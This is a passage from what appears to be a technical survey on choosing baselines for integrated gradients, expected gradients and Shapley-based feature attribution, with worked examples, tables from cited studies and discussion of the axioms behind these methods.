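Blurring also removes information gradually. Sturmfels and colleagues find it attractive because a blurred picture is close to what people mean by missing visual detail. It works less well when the evidence is a large patch of colour. If a network recognises tomatoes by their redness, a blurred tomato is still red, and the score may barely fall. By completeness, the attributions then sum to almost zero, even though the network classifies the image as a tomato with high confidence. Stronger blurring would eventually mix the red into the background, but there is no obvious point at which to stop.

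The maximum-distance baseline more clearly fails to represent missingness. It turns a dark cat on a pale floor into a white cat on a black floor, and the cat's outline is still easy to see. Sturmfels and colleagues reject it for this reason.

### Missing words

For language models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using an all-zero embedding for each token as the baseline. They concede that no word has this embedding, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a word of no importance would have an embedding of zero.

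The zero embedding fails the shift test. If a developer adds the same vector to every word embedding and adjusts the next layer so that the model's outputs stay the same, the zero vector's position relative to the word embeddings still changes.

The alternatives are padding tokens and the mask tokens that hide words during pre-training. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, compared a model's output on baselines made of each token, for texts of different lengths:

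| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Some researchers prefer the mask token because the model's output for it is closer to the near-zero value recommended in the integrated gradients (IG) paper. The advantage appears only in longer texts, and the two baselines score almost the same for a single token.

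It's also unclear that an output near zero means what they want it to mean. Some of the outputs exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably logits, the raw outputs before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a single logit near zero doesn't determine its label's probability. With two labels, if both logits are 0, each label has a probability of 50%. If the second logit is 5 instead, the first label's probability is 0.7%.

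Sinha Roy and Kundu attribute the result to pre-training, which they say makes the mask token equally unbiased towards all words in the vocabulary. But a model with no bias towards any word at a masked position may still be biased towards classifying the text as positive. They also suspect that training alters the padding token's embedding, which would explain why that token isn't neutral.

Their method beat ordinary IG and the earlier Discretized IG on most measures in tests on sentiment classification of film reviews. It differs from Discretized IG in both its baseline, which is the mask token rather than padding, and its path through the embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show how much the mask token contributed. For models without a mask token, such as GPT, they suggest using zeros or padding instead.

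### Inputs unlike the training data

Black images, noise and sequences of mask tokens are out of distribution for most networks. Training constrains a network's output only on inputs similar to the training data, so its output on these baselines depends largely on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

Suppose both features are at least ½ in all the data. The ReLU in the worked network, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), is then always on, so the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 makes exactly the same predictions on this data. At the baseline (0, 0), however, the network outputs 0 and the linear model outputs −1. For the input (1, 1), IG with this baseline gives attributions of (4/3, 2/3) for the network and (2, 1) for the linear model. With a baseline of (½, ½), which is within the range of the data, it gives (1, ½) for both models.

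Every point on the line from (½, ½) to (1, 1) also lies within the range of the data, which helps in this example. Photographs don't have this property, since the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. Sturmfels and colleagues say the use of such unfamiliar inputs is still debated.

### Training on the missing state

A developer can partly address this problem by replacing random features of each training example with a placeholder for missing values and training the network to predict the right answer from the rest. For blood sugar, the placeholder could be a zero together with an extra feature that is 1 if the value was measured and 0 if it wasn't. The network can then learn to distinguish a missing measurement from a fatal reading of zero.

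Training of this kind gives the missing state a definite meaning. If the training minimises squared error, the best prediction with some features missing is the average outcome among examples that have the same values for the remaining features. "Missing" therefore means "unknown". As a side effect, the prediction may hardly change when a patient's weight is missing but the waist measurement isn't, because the waist measurement carries much of the same information.

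IG also passes through the states between the missing state and the actual input, and these may be strange even if both ends are familiar. Halfway between "not measured" and a normal reading of 5, the blood sugar is 2.5, which is dangerously low, and the extra feature is ½, which means neither measured nor missing. If blood sugar is the only missing feature, this doesn't affect the total, because by completeness the attributions of the value and the extra feature add up to the prediction with the reading minus the prediction without it. If several features are missing, however, the division of credit among them depends on how the network behaves in these intermediate states.

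Pre-training already gives masked language models some of this training, but it hides only some of the words in each text, so a text made up entirely of masks is still unusual.

A more direct approach is to add the baseline to the training data, with a target of 0.5 for a model that has two labels. An all-zero input can then represent both absence and neutrality. But this controls the model's output only at the baseline, not along the line from there to the input. It also requires training the model, so an auditor who has to explain a finished model can't use it.

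### Baselines on the decision boundary

Other researchers choose as the baseline any input that produces a neutral output. Tan's rule, for example, picks the input on which the model is most uncertain. Izzo and colleagues (2020) had earlier made the same move from missingness to neutrality in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. According to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, they worked backwards from a neutral output to an input, but could do this only for single-layer networks.

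The *Guidelines* paper proposes Informed Baseline Search for deeper networks. The method applies to classifiers with two labels. It defines the best baseline as one that resembles the data, lies on the decision boundary (where both labels score 0.5), and is the closest such point to the input.

The search begins at an example and repeatedly moves towards a randomly chosen example with the opposite label. The length of each move depends on how far the score is from 0.5. At a score of 0.9, the first move covers 40% of the distance to the chosen example, and later moves can also shrink according to a schedule. Once the score is close enough to 0.5, the search stores the point as a boundary point. After many searches, the user picks the boundary point nearest to the input.

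Choosing the nearest boundary point ensures that the line from there to the input doesn't cross the boundary again, because any other crossing would be closer to the input. A sampled collection of boundary points gives a weaker guarantee, since it may not include the nearest one.

The paper also claims that this baseline makes all the attributions positive, and treats that as a sign of a good explanation. In a linear model the claim is true for a simple reason. The shortest route to the boundary runs in the direction of the weights, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is proportional to wᵢ. IG multiplies this difference by wᵢ again, which gives

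IGᵢ = (f(x) − f(x′)) · wᵢ² / (w₁² + … + w_d²).

Squares can't be negative, so all the attributions have the same sign, which is positive whenever the score is higher at the input than at the baseline. But the weights alone determine each feature's share of the total. If the weights are 4 and 2, the first feature gets 80% of the credit for every input. Such an attribution describes the model in general and contains almost no information about the input the user wanted to explain.

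When every attribution is positive by construction, the signs also become uninformative. The paper argues that in medicine the sign should show whether an increase in a feature, such as the volume of a brain region, moves a patient towards one diagnosis or the other.

All the experiments used synthetic data, including simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 were informative. On both two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a program that computes boundaries exactly in two dimensions, which is good evidence that the search finds boundary points. The evidence about the attributions is much weaker, consisting of individual examples in which the nearest boundary point gave only positive attributions and a distant one gave both positive and negative attributions.

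### How many neutral inputs there are

The distant baseline in those examples was on the boundary too, so it was equally neutral. A small diagnostic model shows how far apart such baselines can be. Let x₁ and x₂ be the severity of two symptoms, each from 0 to 1, and let the model's output be the log-odds of a disease:

f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 5.

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. A patient with both symptoms at full severity, (1, 1), has log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%.

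| Baseline | Log-odds at baseline | IG for x₁ | IG for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no symptoms | −5 | 4 | 2 |
| (¾, 1), neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, ½), neutral | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.9), nearest neutral point | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The attribution goes entirely to x₁, entirely to x₂, or mostly to x₁, depending on which of the three neutral baselines is used. Requiring the baseline to be realistic doesn't narrow the choice, because all three describe possible patients.

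With more features, there are more neutral baselines to choose from. Requiring a score of exactly 0.5 imposes one equation, so with d features, the inputs that satisfy it usually form a surface of d − 1 dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but requiring a uniform prediction over 1,000 labels imposes only 999 equations. If any image satisfies them, a very large family of images normally does, and a further rule is needed to pick one. The nearest-point rule is one option, but as an earlier example showed, its result changes when a feature is measured in different units.

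### A path towards a uniform prediction

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) derive the baseline from the input rather than choosing it in advance. Their method gradually changes the input until the network's prediction is as close to uniform as the procedure can get, then uses the result as the baseline.

The method sets a schedule of target predictions for the path. A network's scores p₁, …, p_C add up to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere. The schedule follows the shortest arc on that sphere from the current prediction to the uniform one. With two labels and a starting prediction of (0.9, 0.1), for example, the halfway target is about (0.72, 0.28), whereas a straight average would give (0.7, 0.3). At each step, the method looks for a small change to the image that brings the prediction closer to the next target. It then adds up gradients along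 the resulting path, as IG does, and reverses the sign so that the attributions run from the endpoint to the input.

On its own, this procedure could reach a uniform prediction through an adversarial alteration, which is the elephant problem again. Martino and Tschiatschek cite adversarial examples as a reason for penalising changes that are not smooth across the image. The penalties made the changes more coherent, where previously the image had changed in speckles. Because smoothness is a condition on the input, the method combines a requirement on the output with one on the input, much as the 2017 paper did.

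The endpoint can also miss its target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it misses, from 0 for a uniform prediction to about 6.9 when all the score is on one of 1,000 labels. With no limit on how far the image could move in a step, the divergence averaged 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.44 for ResNet-50. The latter is equivalent to spreading the score evenly over about 88 labels, which is still a considerable preference. Limiting the steps, as the full method does, tended to increase the divergence. It often made the attributions add up more accurately, but for ResNet-50 their sum was still wrong by 42% on average.

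The attributions are always relative to the endpoint that the path actually reached, so describing them as a comparison with a uniform prediction is inaccurate to a degree that varies between networks. The endpoint also depends on the step limits and smoothness penalties, so choosing these settings partly determines the baseline. The method is also slow. Explaining one image with ResNet-152 took 319 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for IG with 300 steps on the same hardware.

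Martino and Tschiatschek mention a tie between two chosen labels as an alternative to a uniform prediction for defining neutrality. If a network assigns similar probabilities to "wolf" and "husky", a user may care about the point where those two are equally likely, but not about making "teapot" just as likely.

### Outputs with no neutral value

Some models have no output that represents neutrality, as a tie between classes does in a classifier. If a model predicts house prices, an output of zero means that the house is worthless. In a temperature forecast, the meaning of zero depends on the scale.

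Cui and Fan raise this objection with DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs. For each object it returns a label score and the coordinates of a box around it. A natural zero would be a probability of zero for the score and the origin for the coordinates. But no input is likely to produce both, and a completely black image doesn't, because DETR still returns boxes and scores for it.

They conclude that the near-zero condition is a mistake and that the input alone should determine the baseline. The model's outputs on a black image then serve as the reference values. If the left edge of a box is at 0.3 of the image's width for the photograph and at 0.5 for the black image, the attributions explain a difference of −0.2. This works for every kind of output and makes the comparison explicit. To explain an output in terms of an inner layer's activations, they run the black image through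 the network and use its activations at that layer as the baseline. Setting the activations to zero might not correspond to any image.

Cui and Fan's case for a black baseline is weaker. They argue that people and models both understand images through pixel values, for which the implicit baseline is 0, but the shift test showed that any number can stand for black. They allow any reasonable input as the baseline, depending on what the user wants to compare, and keep black as the default for explaining only the image itself.

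They also say that finding an input that produces a desired output is almost impossible. Informed Baseline Search finds such inputs for two labels, at least on synthetic data, so justifying the choice of one neutral input among the many that exist seems harder than finding one.

### When absence and neutrality conflict

In the diagnostic model, the baseline with no symptoms has log-odds of −5, or a probability of 0.7%. It meets both of the 2017 conditions, a score near zero and an absence of symptoms, but it isn't neutral, because the model predicts with near certainty that such a person is healthy. Every neutral baseline describes a person with at least one severe symptom. No valid input is both neutral and free of symptoms, because the only patient without symptoms is (0, 0).

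The conflict between absence and neutrality remains if "missing" is read as "unknown". If one person in 100 has the disease, a model trained on inputs with missing features should predict 0.01 when all of them are missing. Raising that prediction to 0.5 takes evidence that is 99 times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones, so a neutral baseline for a rare disease has to contain strong evidence of the disease. Training the model to output 0.5 when every feature is missing would make that input neutral, but 0.5 would be the wrong estimate for a patient about whom nothing is known.

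Absence can identify a single baseline if the model's training data consistently used one state to represent missing features. Most networks have no such state, so black, noise and blur are all defensible choices. Neutrality needs an extra rule to identify a single baseline, even in the simplest linear model. In the example, choosing between absence and neutrality also changes the explanation. The patient's first symptom contributes twice as much as the second when the baseline is a person with no symptoms, but it contributes nothing when the baseline is a borderline patient at (1, ½), who has that symptom to the same degree. A doctor would use the baseline without symptoms to find out why this patient is at higher risk than a healthy person, and a borderline case to find out what put the patient over the threshold for diagnosis.

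## Baselines chosen as a comparison, and averages over many baselines

A doctor who compares a patient with a healthy person and then with a borderline case is asking two different questions, so the attributions differ. Many researchers conclude from cases like this that an attribution answers the question "why this output rather than that one?", where the baseline determines "that one". They advise users to choose a baseline by deciding which other output they want to compare against.

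In the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a baseline by asking themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They say that answering this requires knowledge of the field, and that it is sometimes best to use several baselines.

Their two DNA baselines, background letter frequencies and shuffled copies of the sequence, make different comparisons. Suppose a model counts the letter G, and a sequence of ten letters contains five of them. The background baseline has 0.2 of a G at every position, or 2 in total, so the attributions add up to 5 − 2 = 3. Every shuffled copy still contains five Gs, so with those baselines the attributions add up to 0. The background frequencies are better for finding out why a sequence scores higher than typical DNA, while shuffled copies are better for finding out whether the order of the letters matters.

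### Explanations as contrasts

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by Miller of how people explain things to each other. Miller found that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, answering questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" He credits this insight to work by Lipton from 1990.

Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to attribution in *The Explanation Game*. Taly also co-wrote the IG paper, which called for a baseline with no signal. He and Merrick instead accept any baseline, provided that the user reads the attributions relative to it, but they add that the comparison should be relevant. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted.

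In their procedure, the user formulates a contrastive question that picks out a group of baselines, approximates the attributions against a sample from that group, and then summarises the results. They use Shapley values, but the argument also applies to IG, because for any single baseline both kinds of attribution add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The choice of baseline can matter a lot when explaining a loan decision. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debts, with both in thousands of dollars, and approves those who score at least 50. Someone with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 20, so the lender turns them down.

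| Baseline | Income | Debts | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 60 | 20 | 60 | −40 | 0 |
| Barely approved applicant | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 | −30 |

Comparing the rejected applicant with two different baselines gives two different explanations, both correct. The rejected applicant earns less than the average applicant but has similar debts, so income accounts for the whole difference in the model's output. The barely approved applicant earns the same as the rejected one but owes less, so with that baseline debts account for the whole difference.

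Merrick and Taly tried something similar on a model that estimates default risk, using data from Lending Club. They explained the risk score of 0.28 that the model gave an applicant with a high income. That score was too high for approval if the lender accepts 15% of applications.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score of the baselines | 0.14 | 0.05 |
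| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

They conclude that someone who compared the applicant with everybody would wrongly dismiss the last three features as unimportant for the rejection. The differences are much larger than the sampling error, which was below 0.001, but less striking than in the invented example. Recently opened accounts come first in both columns, making up about three quarters of the total in one and half in the other. The accepted applicants had an average risk of only 0.05, so many of them were probably far from the cut-off. A comparison with barely approved applicants might give different results.

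### A baseline from a rival class

In a classifier, the obvious contrast is with another label. To find out why a network labels a picture "apple" rather than "orange", a user could explain the difference between the two scores using a zero baseline. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) argue in *GANMEX* that this fails because the orange score is likely to stay near zero along the path from the baseline to the apple. The difference is then almost the same as the apple score, so the heatmap can highlight the apple's round shape even though oranges are also round. In their experiments, heatmaps with a zero baseline barely changed when they chose a different rival label.

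GANMEX generates a new image to serve as the baseline. The network must assign this image to the rival class, and the image must look realistic and stay close to the input. To meet all three requirements, the method looks for the x′ that minimises

‖x − x′‖ − log R(x′) − log S(x′),

where R(x′) is the probability that x′ is a realistic image and S(x′) is the network's score for the rival class. In practice, Shih and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The classifier under study judges whether each generated image belongs to the rival class.

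When a handwritten 0 is compared with a 6, the generated baseline keeps the C-shaped left side of the digit, erases the top right corner and closes the lower loop. The attributions concentrate on the strokes that changed, because IG assigns zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. The same property hid the black parts of the killer whale, but here it is useful because it leaves out the parts the two digits share, which the user wants to ignore.

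Shih and colleagues measured the effect on photographs made by pasting objects onto background scenes. The attributions should fall on the object when two classes share a scene but contain different objects, and on the scene when the classes share an object. The score divides the average size of the attributions in the shared region by the average in the region that differs, so a lower score is better.

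| Baseline for IG | Different object | Different scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image from the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images from the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both columns, and the zero baseline did very badly when only the scene differed. But GANMEX's score of 1.027 in that column means that the shared object still received slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. Random images from the rival class did nearly as well there, and they don't require training a GAN.

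A generated baseline can also reflect the GAN more than the classifier. Shih and colleagues trained a GAN without the classifier, and it produced similar baselines. But when they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, neither the baselines nor the heatmaps changed much, so the heatmaps showed how the two classes of image differ, regardless of what the classifier had learned. When they included the classifier in the GAN's training, randomizing the weights changed both. This is an improvement, but a new baseline would change the heatmap by itself, so the test can't show how well IG tracks the network once the baseline is fixed. The method also works less well with many classes or few images per class.

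Martino and Tschiatschek note that their method could also use a rival class, by aiming for a prediction that favours that class instead of a uniform one. Researchers who study the internals of language models make a similar comparison with text. For example, they replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a prompt and use the model's activations on the altered prompt as the baseline.

### Climate and weather models

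A model that predicts a quantity has no rival labels to use as a contrast. One example is the climate network in *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). Its input is a map of one year's surface temperatures at 10,512 points, taken from one of 80 simulations of the same climate. It predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations, so it has to ignore chance variation in any one of them. For one simulation's map of 2022, it predicted 15.4 °C, and Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with four baselines.

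| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

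The Himalayas matter a great deal with the 1850–1880 baseline but not with the 0 °C baseline. The choice of method doesn't explain this difference, because for each baseline IG and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps. The two methods probably agree because the network is small and the task nearly linear.

In the comparison with 2025, the tropical Pacific received little attribution, even though a strong El Niño-type pattern in the simulation that year made temperatures there noticeably different from 2022. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to treat El Niño as chance variation. From the 0 °C map, they conclude that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above freezing. This is less convincing, because in a nearly linear network each attribution is roughly a weight times a temperature in degrees Celsius, so warm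 places get large attributions simply because they are far from zero. With temperatures in kelvin and a baseline of zeros, the tropics would lose most of that advantage.

They also claim that a single baseline should be enough for a classifier, because the labels already supply the contrast. The GANMEX experiments count against this. If a user explains the apple score minus the orange score, the attributions add up to that difference at the input minus the same difference at the baseline, so the user still has to choose a baseline after choosing which labels to compare.

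*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compares IG attributions for the Lorenz-63 system under two baselines, with everything else unchanged. With the mean state as the baseline, IG gives the system's two lobes roughly similar importance. With a state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, importance is close to zero for nearby states and grows towards the right lobe. According to the paper, "neither picture is wrong", because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

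The paper also warns that a mean state may never occur, especially when there are many variables, so a mean baseline can be off-distribution too. In loan data, for example, the average applicant might own 0.6 of a house. For weather forecasts, the paper suggests using the average state for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same ensemble (a set of runs with slightly different starting points). However, the average state for that day may also never occur.

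### Expected gradients

A user can avoid impossible averages by averaging the attributions instead of the inputs. Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, does this with the formula

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))].

Expected gradients is the average of the IG attributions over baselines x′ drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data. In the formula, E is the average over these baselines and over positions α chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines.

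Computing a separate IG integral for every training example would be slow, so the software estimates both averages at once:

1. Draw a baseline from the training data and a random position α.
2. Compute the gradient at that position on the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Multiply it by the difference between the input and the baseline.
4. Repeat this k times and average the results.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that this converges more slowly than ordinary IG. Part of the reason is that α is drawn at random, which adds error even if (0, 0) is the only baseline. In the worked network, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), each draw gives (2, 1) if α is above ⅓ and (0, 0) otherwise. With 20 random draws, the sum of the averaged attributions typically misses the correct total of 2 by about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for 20 evenly spaced steps. Halving the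 random error takes four times as many draws, and drawing the baselines at random adds further error.

For a linear model, none of this is necessary. The gradient for feature i is always wᵢ, so

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[x′ᵢ]),

which is IG with the mean as the baseline. The applicant who owns 0.6 of a house therefore gives exactly the same attributions as an average over real applicants.

In a nonlinear model, expected gradients can differ from IG with the mean baseline. Suppose D contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal proportions. In the worked network, IG gives (4/3, 2/3) with the baseline (0, 0), and (0, 0) with the baseline (1, 1) because that baseline is the input itself. Expected gradients averages these to (2/3, 1/3), whereas IG with the mean baseline (½, ½) gives (1, ½).

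Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a feature credit when using the mean baseline gives it none. Suppose a patient's risk is the distance between their blood sugar and the healthy level, and this patient's blood sugar is at the healthy level. If one baseline patient is one unit below that level and another is one unit above it, blood sugar gets an attribution of −1 in each comparison, so expected gradients also gives it −1. The mean of the two baselines is the healthy level, so IG with that baseline gives 0, even though healthy blood sugar lowers the patient's risk.

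### Averages that cancel

Averaging can also hide a feature that matters. For f(x) = x at x = 0, the attribution is +1 with a baseline of −1 and −1 with a baseline of 1. Expected gradients averages these to 0, the same attribution it gives a feature the model ignores.

Averaging attributions over many baselines can hide a feature when its positive and negative attributions cancel. Merrick and Taly found this in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the average attribution to the hour of the day was only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Merrick and Taly used Shapley values, but expected gradients also averages over baselines and can hide a feature for the same reason.

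A small sample of baselines also makes the average imprecise. With 100 random baselines, the average attribution to the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

They recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the average, and grouping the baselines that give similar results. They tried this on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, to explain a surprisingly low prediction for a well-educated person. The average attribution to capital gains was −0.03, but it was −0.70 in a group containing 4.4% of the baselines. Since 0.044 × −0.70 is about −0.03, that group accounts for practically the whole average. In the model, capital gains are very strong evidence of a high income, but few people have any.

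### Choosing the distribution

The paper that introduced expected gradients says the method "eliminates a hyperparameter choice required by integrated gradients", namely the choice of baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* replies that the user now has to choose a distribution of baselines instead, and asks whether the change has only postponed the problem.

The income model suggests that it has. Merrick and Taly also explained the same prediction with baselines whose features they drew uniformly from all possible values.

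| Baselines | Average prediction | Marital status | Relationship | Capital gains | Education | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the data | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Drawn uniformly | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Over 90% of the people in the data, including the person in question, had no capital gains, but a uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero. Most of the uniform baselines therefore had large capital gains, and the attributions mainly explain how this person differs from them.

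*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* makes a reasonable case for drawing baselines from the training data. Supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so using that distribution for the baselines adds no new assumption. It also leaves the user less freedom in choosing a baseline. But the attributions then depend on who is in the dataset. Suppose the lender in the earlier example starts advertising in poorer areas, and the average income of its applicants falls from 60 to 40. The attribution to the rejected applicant's income changes from −40 to 0, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed.

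The full training set may also contain many irrelevant comparisons, such as other rejected applicants, so some researchers choose a narrower distribution. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics that got more meaningful attributions by averaging over background events, meaning collisions without the particle of interest, than by using a baseline of zeros. They also cite recent work that gives more weight to baselines considered more suitable. Such choices can be sensible, but they require the judgement that averaging was supposed to remove.

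### Drawing absent features independently or conditionally

Expected gradients takes each baseline from a single training example. Shapley-based methods such as SHAP evaluate the model with some features present and others absent, so they also need a distribution for the absent features. They can draw these features independently of the present ones, or conditionally on them so that the combination resembles the data.

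Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a moving company. Half of its applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. The company's model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the score is 1 and the average over all applicants is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between gender and lifting ability.

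| Absent features | Being male | Being a good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn independently | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Drawn conditionally | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With independent draws, knowing that someone lifts well doesn't change the expected score, because the method still draws their sex from the whole pool. With conditional draws, knowing this raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so lifting gets half the credit. Merrick and Taly object that this makes a model that uses only sex look as if it also uses lifting ability. Conditional draws also explain the earlier diabetes result, where seven measurements that the model didn't use received attributions.

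Janzing and colleagues defend independent draws on causal grounds. They argue that asking what the model would do with a different value means changing one of its inputs, which leaves the others unchanged.

The argument for conditional draws is that independent draws can create inputs unlike anything in the data. In this example they create women who lift well, and a real model's output for such people might be unreliable. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says that independent draws will typically produce unrealistic states in systems like Lorenz-63. But it also says that conditional draws need assumptions about the distribution that Earth-system data rarely supports, and that nobody has yet measured how much the unrealistic states distort attributions in realistic models. It recommends grouping correlated features and taking baselines from realistic states.

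Chen and colleagues say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the application. Someone checking a hiring model for discrimination needs to know which inputs it uses, so independent draws are better. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease may care about a gene that the model ignored only because another gene carries the same information, and conditional draws can assign it some attribution.

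IG and expected gradients can't provide conditional explanations, because they always give zero attribution to a feature the model ignores. The model's gradient with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the choice of baselines makes no difference. Like independent draws, however, both methods may evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, since they use points along the line from baseline to input.

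### How far a purpose narrows the choice

Treating the baseline as a comparison can change what counts as an error. Merrick and Taly consider a second model for the moving company, which recommends only men who lift well. The model treats the two features symmetrically, but for such a man, independent draws give 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting. They call this difference an artefact of the data. But it is a reasonable result if the question is how this man differs from the other applicants, because 90% of them are men and only half are good lifters. Someone who wanted to give both features equal credit could compare him with a woman who doesn't lift well.

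The purpose of an attribution sometimes determines a single baseline. An engineer who wants to know why a machine's predicted risk of failure rose overnight can use yesterday's sensor readings as the baseline. The resting heartbeat recording from the electrocardiogram study is another example. Both baselines are inputs that actually occurred and that the user has a reason to care about.

Most purposes are less specific. The rejected loan applicant may ask, "Why did you reject me rather than approve me?" For the earlier table, the baseline was a barely approved applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10. Someone with an income of 55 and debts of 20 also scores exactly 50, but using them as the baseline gives income −30 and debts 0. Averaging over everyone who was barely approved makes the answer depend on who happened to apply. The applicant could ask a narrower question, such as which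 of their debts to pay off first, but many users don't have a narrower question. An auditor looking for unknown faults may not know which comparison will reveal them.

The freedom to choose a comparison also lets a company hide discrimination. Suppose the moving company uses the model that recommends every man and no woman, and a rejected woman asks for an explanation. If the company compares her with all applicants, whose average score is 0.9, her score of 0 gives being female an attribution of −0.9. If it compares her only with other women, who also all score 0, every attribution is zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution, which would at least let her see that the company had compared her only with women.

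## Whether axioms or faithfulness tests can single out a baseline

When several baselines suit a user's purpose, a mathematical argument or an experiment might still single one out. Sundararajan and colleagues considered experiments first, but found no way to tell whether a bad result came from the attribution method, a flaw in the network, or the unnatural images used in the test. They therefore turned to axioms, requirements that any attribution method ought to satisfy, and looked for the method that satisfies them all.

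### The uniqueness claims of 2017

Their argument has two steps. The first is about path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further axioms:

- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
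- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output gets zero.

The second step picks the path. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A method preserves symmetry if symmetric features get equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG's straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

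IG satisfies all five axioms with any baseline. The reasons already given for completeness and implementation invariance don't depend on the baseline. Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, and dummy holds because the gradient with respect to an unused feature is zero along the path from any baseline.

The symmetry axiom mentions the baseline but rules none out. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of (1, 1), and a baseline of (0, 1) gives (1, 0). In the second case, the attributions differ even though the features are symmetric, but this doesn't violate the axiom, which applies only if the two features have the same baseline value. Even an unrelated image would satisfy all five axioms as the baseline for a photograph.

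The axioms come from economics, where the problem is to divide a project's cost among its participants according to what each demands. The baseline there is zero demand, which costs nothing, so nobody has to choose it. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the two problems are the same "with the benchmark fixed at the zero vector". But zero demand is a real situation with a known cost, and a photograph has no equivalent.

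In later work, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as a function of the input, the baseline and the model, so the user has to supply a baseline before any axiom applies. The same problem remains for methods that average over many baselines, such as expected gradients. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the axioms to these methods, but the extended axioms hold for any distribution of baselines, so they give no reason to prefer the training data to random noise.

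### Corrections and new characterisations

Both 2017 claims needed repair. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first is false because it relies on a theorem that assumes costs never fall when demand rises and cost shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, and attributions can be negative. Without those restrictions, the four axioms also allow paths that double back.

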